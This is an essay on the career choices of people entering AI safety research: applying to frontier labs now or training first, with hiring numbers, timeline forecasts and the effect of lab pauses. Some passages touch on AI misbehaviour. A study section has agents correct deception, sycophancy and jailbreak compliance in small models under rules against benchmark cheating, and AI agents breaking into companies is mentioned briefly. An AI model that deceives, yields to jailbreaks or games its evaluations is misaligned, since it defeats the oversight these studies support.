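In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for external evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These evaluators would see much of what a lab's safety researchers see but work for someone else. For applicants who want to influence how labs build superhuman AI, working as an evaluator could be an alternative to working at a lab.

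The main advantage of embedded evaluators would be independence. A lab employee who finds a serious problem has to persuade her managers to delay a product, while an embedded evaluator could report it to her outside employer, and perhaps to the public if her contract allowed. But the evaluator would have less power to fix the problem, because she may only be able to object to a model after it is trained, while a lab researcher can change how the company trains the next one.

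Some of this work already exists. Two outside organisations published their own analyses of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has arranged for METR to review its incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body to write safety standards by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. None of these plans includes a number of jobs, and the first jobs will probably go to experienced people, since a newcomer would struggle to judge a frontier lab's work unsupervised.

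Outside evaluators would compete with labs for staff, probably with less money. American companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners, and new petitions carry a $100,000 fee. The fee is small compared with what an average Anthropic employee costs, but it could prevent a small non-profit from hiring someone. On the other hand, every researcher who leaves a lab to become an evaluator may create a vacancy at the lab.

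### Safety research that AI can do

Anthropic published evidence in August 2026 that AI can do some safety research better and far more cheaply than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to correct in small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

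Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the existing research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, but it was zero if any benchmark result did not improve. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

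The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours each, and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

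Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted ideas without seeing how the ideas scored or getting a chance to improve them. The agents' figure also exaggerates their success, because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the top score among that many is likely to be partly luck. A human researcher who could run 150 experiments would surely have done better too.

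Another part of the study is more worrying for researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. People in earlier interviews and surveys mostly expected to keep the work of choosing what to try, but here human direction didn't help. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, though, so they were already relying heavily on human thinking.

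The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each. Running five of them for the full 48 hours cost $960, which would buy less than seven hours of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour the study paid people. Training the models for all 150 attempts took about 75 hours on a single chip, which is trivial for a frontier lab.

People still chose the faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules against cheating. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people decide how to measure a fault, agents search for promising fixes, and people refine them. Measurement matters a lot because the methods agents developed on only one benchmark failed to carry over to others. Each fault needs four to six safety benchmarks, counting the hidden one. Correcting a hundred faults this way would require several hundred benchmarks, and someone would have to make sure that they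 measured the right things.

If agents take over much of the work, the number of safety researchers a lab needs will depend on whether it wants to fix a short list of known faults or keep looking for new ones. Suppose a lab has 20 researchers correcting ten faults, and agents take over three quarters of the work. It then needs only five researchers to correct those ten faults, but 25 to correct fifty. A lab is more likely to keep looking for faults if it is seriously worried about what its models might do than if it sees safety mainly as a review to pass.

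Some safety problems, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors), have no reliable benchmark, so a mistaken fix could look like a good one. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because work on them is safer to automate. Work on problems without reliable benchmarks should need people for longer, but labs are already trying to automate it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to use AI for research on scalable oversight.

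Some of the people building these tools are newcomers. Chen and colleagues did their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research placement for people who may want to join the field. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an earlier agent in March that corrects safety faults with little human help, and its lead researcher also did the work in that program. Newcomers can evidently still do useful safety research, even if some of it reduces the need for other safety researchers.

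### Computing power and commercial pressure

Safety researchers compete with the rest of the lab for computing power. When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that the Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get enough of it. A lab has less reason to hire more safety researchers if it won't give them more chips. How much this limits hiring depends heavily on the type of research. The August study needed very little computing power for each experiment, but studying dangerous behaviour that appears only in the largest models can require a lot.

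Pauses can benefit safety researchers, as when OpenAI gave safety work priority during its Astra pause in August 2026. Labs that slow the training of more capable models could move chips and people to safety work. Outsiders would not benefit in proportion to the extra work, because labs could give it to researchers whose projects they had paused, as Anthropic did with some of its researchers in the spring.

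Commercial pressure could also hold safety hiring down. OpenAI described the break-up of its preparedness team as streamlining before its stock-market listing, after Altman told staff to drop "side quests". The Irish Times reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also feared Chinese competition and worried that an agreement between them to slow down might break antitrust law. The money a lab loses when a safety team delays a launch is also easier to measure than the money it saves when the team prevents an accident.

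But investors and customers may care about safety after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and holding back a finished model probably costs far more than a year's pay for a large safety team. Yet a company can spend heavily on safety through delays, computing power and extra work for existing staff, and still hire few new researchers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could show whether safety openings are rising if the labs label them clearly.

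### More openings and worse odds

The number of people trying to enter the field has grown quickly. Research fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced supervisors for a few months, are the usual way in, and 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish one in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Applicants can apply to several, so their overall chances are better. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes would have a 14% chance of getting into at least one.

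MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the number of new jobs. If the technical field had 620 full-time researchers in 2025 and grew by 21%, it added only about 130 jobs in a year, or one for every 15 to 19 people finishing a fellowship in 2026.

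Several things probably explain the mismatch. The count of 620 is probably too low, some people do more than one fellowship, others go into policy or start a doctorate, and departures create vacancies. MATS is also unusually prestigious, and its earlier graduates faced much less competition. An applicant who expects an 80% chance of a job after an ordinary fellowship in 2026 is probably too optimistic, and a job in the field isn't necessarily at a frontier lab.

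Rapid growth in openings won't help an applicant if competition grows faster or if labs give the extra jobs to experienced people. The figures below are invented, but both changes have happened to some degree, since fellowships have multiplied and Anthropic has given beginners a much smaller share of its technical jobs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety openings at labs | 200 | 300 |
| Share open to newcomers | 60% | 40% |
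| Openings for newcomers | 120 | 120 |
| Newcomers applying | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Chance for each newcomer | 10% | 5% |

In this example, labs advertise 50% more safety jobs, but a newcomer's chance of getting one still halves. An experienced researcher's prospects are much better than before, because the openings reserved for experienced researchers rise from 80 to 180.

The two groups fare so differently partly because safety organisations struggle to find people who can manage research, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. If a team has four experienced researchers who can each supervise two beginners, it can take eight beginners. After that, another excellent graduate is of little use to the team until it hires a fifth supervisor, who would make room for two more beginners. The new supervisor wouldn't have to be an outstanding researcher, because managing research takes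 different skills from doing it.

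## How timing affects people who want to join a safety team

An applicant can be too late to influence a lab's important decisions even while the lab is still hiring. Suppose someone applies to a safety team in January 2027, gets an offer in March and starts in May. If she needs six months to learn the lab's methods and earn her colleagues' trust, she won't be useful until November. That would be too late to affect a decision the lab makes in October about how to train and control its most powerful AI.

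Her window therefore closes months before the lab's. The gap is shorter for experienced people, who need less training, and longer for anyone the lab initially keeps off its most secret projects.

A safety researcher can also lose a lab's trust after earning it. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The employees dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whichever account is right, they lost their influence inside the company while it was under intense pressure over safety.

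### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, someone who applies now has a 10% chance of getting a job. If they train for a year first, their chance rises to 25%, provided the lab is still hiring, which has probability q. A recruit needs six months to become useful, and their work counts only if they do it before the critical period, when the lab decides how it will build superhuman AI.

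expected useful months = chance of a job × useful months before the critical period

| Critical period begins in | Apply now | Train for a year, then apply |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.10 × 18 = 1.8 | 0.25 × 6 × q = 1.5q |
| 60 months | 0.10 × 54 = 5.4 | 0.25 × 42 × q = 10.5q |

With 24 months left, applying now is better for every value of q, because training yields at most 1.5 months even if the window is certain to stay open. With 60 months left, training first is better if q is above about 0.51.

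How far away the critical period must be for training to be the better choice depends heavily on q. If q is 1, it must be more than 26 months away. If q is 0.6, it must be more than 42 months away. If q is 0.4 or lower, training is never the better choice, because the overall chance of getting a job is then no higher than the 10% available today.

The 25% is also optimistic if many more people apply or labs keep shifting towards experienced recruits. If a year of training raised the chance to only 15%, q would have to be above about 0.86 for training first to be the better choice in the 60-month case.

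But few applicants have to choose between applying now and training first, since someone the lab rejects can train for a year and try again. If the first rejection doesn't affect her later chances, she expects 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.5q useful months in the 24-month case and 5.4 + 0.9 × 10.5q in the 60-month case. In both cases, this is more than she would expect from either choice alone, as long as q is above zero.

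A rejection is some evidence that she is a weaker candidate, since the people a lab turns down are weaker on average than those it accepts. Suppose everyone the lab would hire now would also get in after training. If the hiring window stays open, applying twice then doesn't raise anyone's chance of eventually getting a job, but the 10% who get in at once gain an extra year of useful work, so applying now is still the better choice.

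Applying early could be a mistake if a bad first application counted against her. In the 60-month case with q at 1, it would be a mistake only if the rejection cut her later chance from 25% to below about 13.5%. A hopeless application might do that at a small organisation where the same person reads both applications. Applying also takes time that she could spend training, but a few weeks of preparation is a small loss compared with a year's delay.

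### What current forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of research automation. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The group projected that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the *AI 2027* pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

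The update also gives a simpler calculation based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that they already work twice as fast with AI as without it. He expects the gain over normal speed to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when programmers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

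That date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure and changing nothing else gives a wait of about 44 months. Anthropic's staff survey gave a speed-up of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The three estimates fall on both sides of the example's 26-month dividing line.

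Other forecasts are slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It criticises that model for depending too much on how quickly AI becomes able to complete longer tasks, since changing one assumption about this could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagree so strongly about that assumption. Even so, Brendan, one of the update's three authors, puts the chance of an automated coder at only 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

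The table applies the example to several of these dates, counting from December 2026 and setting q at 0.8. The last column assumes that a first rejection doesn't hurt a second application.

| If the critical period began in | Months away | Apply now only | Train first | Apply now and again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (automated coder at 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's earlier median for an automated coder) | 18 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
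| End of 2028 (Clark's 60% date for AI that builds its successor) | 24 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Mid-2032 (METR's 99% automation) | 66 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 14.6 |

These forecasts are for different events, and none is for the critical period itself. Safety researchers might still have plenty of important work after an automated coder exists, in which case the first two rows are too pessimistic. But a lab could make decisions that are hard to reverse well before it automates 99% of its research.

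An applicant also shouldn't plan around the median alone. Suppose she gives the 24-month case a 60% chance and the 60-month case 40%, with q at 0.8 in both. Her median falls in the short case, where applying now is better. But averaged over both cases, applying now gives her 3.2 useful months and training first gives her 4.1, because she could do much more work in the long case. She should therefore train first if she can apply only once.

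This assumes that a month of work is worth the same in both cases. It may be worth more if time is short, since fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem. In this example, applying now becomes the better choice if a month in the short case is worth more than about 3.3 months in the long one.

### Advice on applying now or training first

Recent advice mostly favours starting soon, with training that takes months instead of years. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), last revised in November, lists funded programmes for people outside the usual route from university into a lab. Most say they don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. But they run only once or twice a year and accept applications for a short time, and many winter programmes had stopped taking applications by October. Missing a deadline can therefore mean waiting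 six months or more. When nothing is open, the guide recommends filling in programmes' expression-of-interest forms.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends a similar pace in a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. He suggests a short course of reading, then talking to people at the organisations one wants to join and asking them what to do in the next three months to be the best candidate for a particular job. He also advises applying widely and finishing a real piece of work to show employers. Todd says people can move into operations, communications or policy jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He doesn't claim that a beginner can become an alignment researcher at a frontier lab that fast.

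Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest dates. He describes three scenarios, ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and thinks the right choice also depends on career stage. A senior government official can use her influence now and might have less later. A new graduate has little influence to lose by spending a year learning, and could have far more in five years. For example, training might raise the graduate's chance of a job from 2% to 20%, but an experienced engineer's only from 30% to 35%.

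80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives people already at frontier labs a more urgent message, that their expertise and influence "may disappear soon". Its examples of people who used such influence well include Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who both left OpenAI, so the warning isn't necessarily a reason to stay. Leung eventually became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

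The main argument for long training is personal fit. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone deciding on a doctorate should think more about how well it suits her than about when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasts are very uncertain, and choosing a path that suits her can easily matter more than predicting the date correctly.

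This is good advice for choosing between two paths of similar length, but a doctorate is long enough that timing matters. If it takes four years and the graduate needs another six months to become useful, she contributes nothing at a lab in the 24-month case and has six useful months there in the 60-month case. Even if the doctorate guaranteed her a job while the window was open, it would be better than applying now only if q were above 0.9.

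The calculation undervalues doctorates because it leaves out the research students do during them. A student who works on AI safety from her first year may contribute more than she would in a junior job. She can also apply to labs during the doctorate and leave if one makes her an offer. A student who must spend two years on courses before choosing her own subject has a much weaker reason to start one.

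### Doubts about joining a lab at all

In the example, every useful month counts as a benefit. But if a recruit's work helps a lab build dangerous AI sooner, joining earlier makes things worse. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls lab work an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that its impact is hard to assess and that some people could do substantial harm.

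Some critics think nobody should join a safety team. They argue that no lab has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. If she did find something important, a confidentiality agreement might stop her from sharing it outside the lab. People have also left labs for related reasons, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

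The disagreement depends partly on whether careful labs make other labs more careful. Dario Amodei argues that they do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic speeds up the race to superhuman AI and sets far too low a standard of safety. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz could still work on safety at a university, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

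Those jobs have time limits too, but there is no shortage of useful work. Todd says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to take on only one or two a quarter. Even at two a quarter, it would need nearly four years to start them all. A researcher who finds that the labs have stopped hiring, or who doesn't want to work at one, could therefore still be useful elsewhere.

### Pauses, slowdowns and the window

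The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so deliberate slowdowns would push the dates back. Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources towards safety. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

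A six-week pause lengthens the hiring window by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company can keep improving its methods while the training run is on hold because its research continues.

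The proposed waiting periods could have more effect. They would require a lab that had built a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law start by requiring 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has agreed to try 14 days voluntarily.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
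| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days (to dangerous capabilities) |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months |

Lifland assumes in his estimates that labs keep applying the waiting periods as AI improves. For the longer period, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he stresses that the results are very uncertain.

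In the worked example, each extra month before the critical period adds 0.10 useful months for someone who applies now and 0.25q for someone who trains first, so a slowdown helps the second person more if q is above 0.4. Two extra months would extend the 24-month case to 26 months, when the two choices are equally good if the window is certain to stay open. A three-year slowdown would extend the 24-month case to 60 months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, probably with China's agreement. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

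A slowdown would give people more time to join a safety team only if labs kept hiring during it, and public accounts of the pauses mostly describe labs moving existing staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work before its November announcement, and was adding more than 100 others. Like Anthropic's transfers in the spring, these moves may leave fewer openings for outsiders, but they included senior technical leaders who might eventually supervise newcomers.

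Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says usually makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression. Either way, caution affects which lab people choose. This doesn't show that a pause creates more openings, and a lab admired for its caution may attract more applicants for each opening.

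Tighter security could also use up some of the extra time. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. If those restrictions meant that a newcomer took nine months to become useful instead of six, she would lose three months, more than she would gain from a two-month delay to the critical period.
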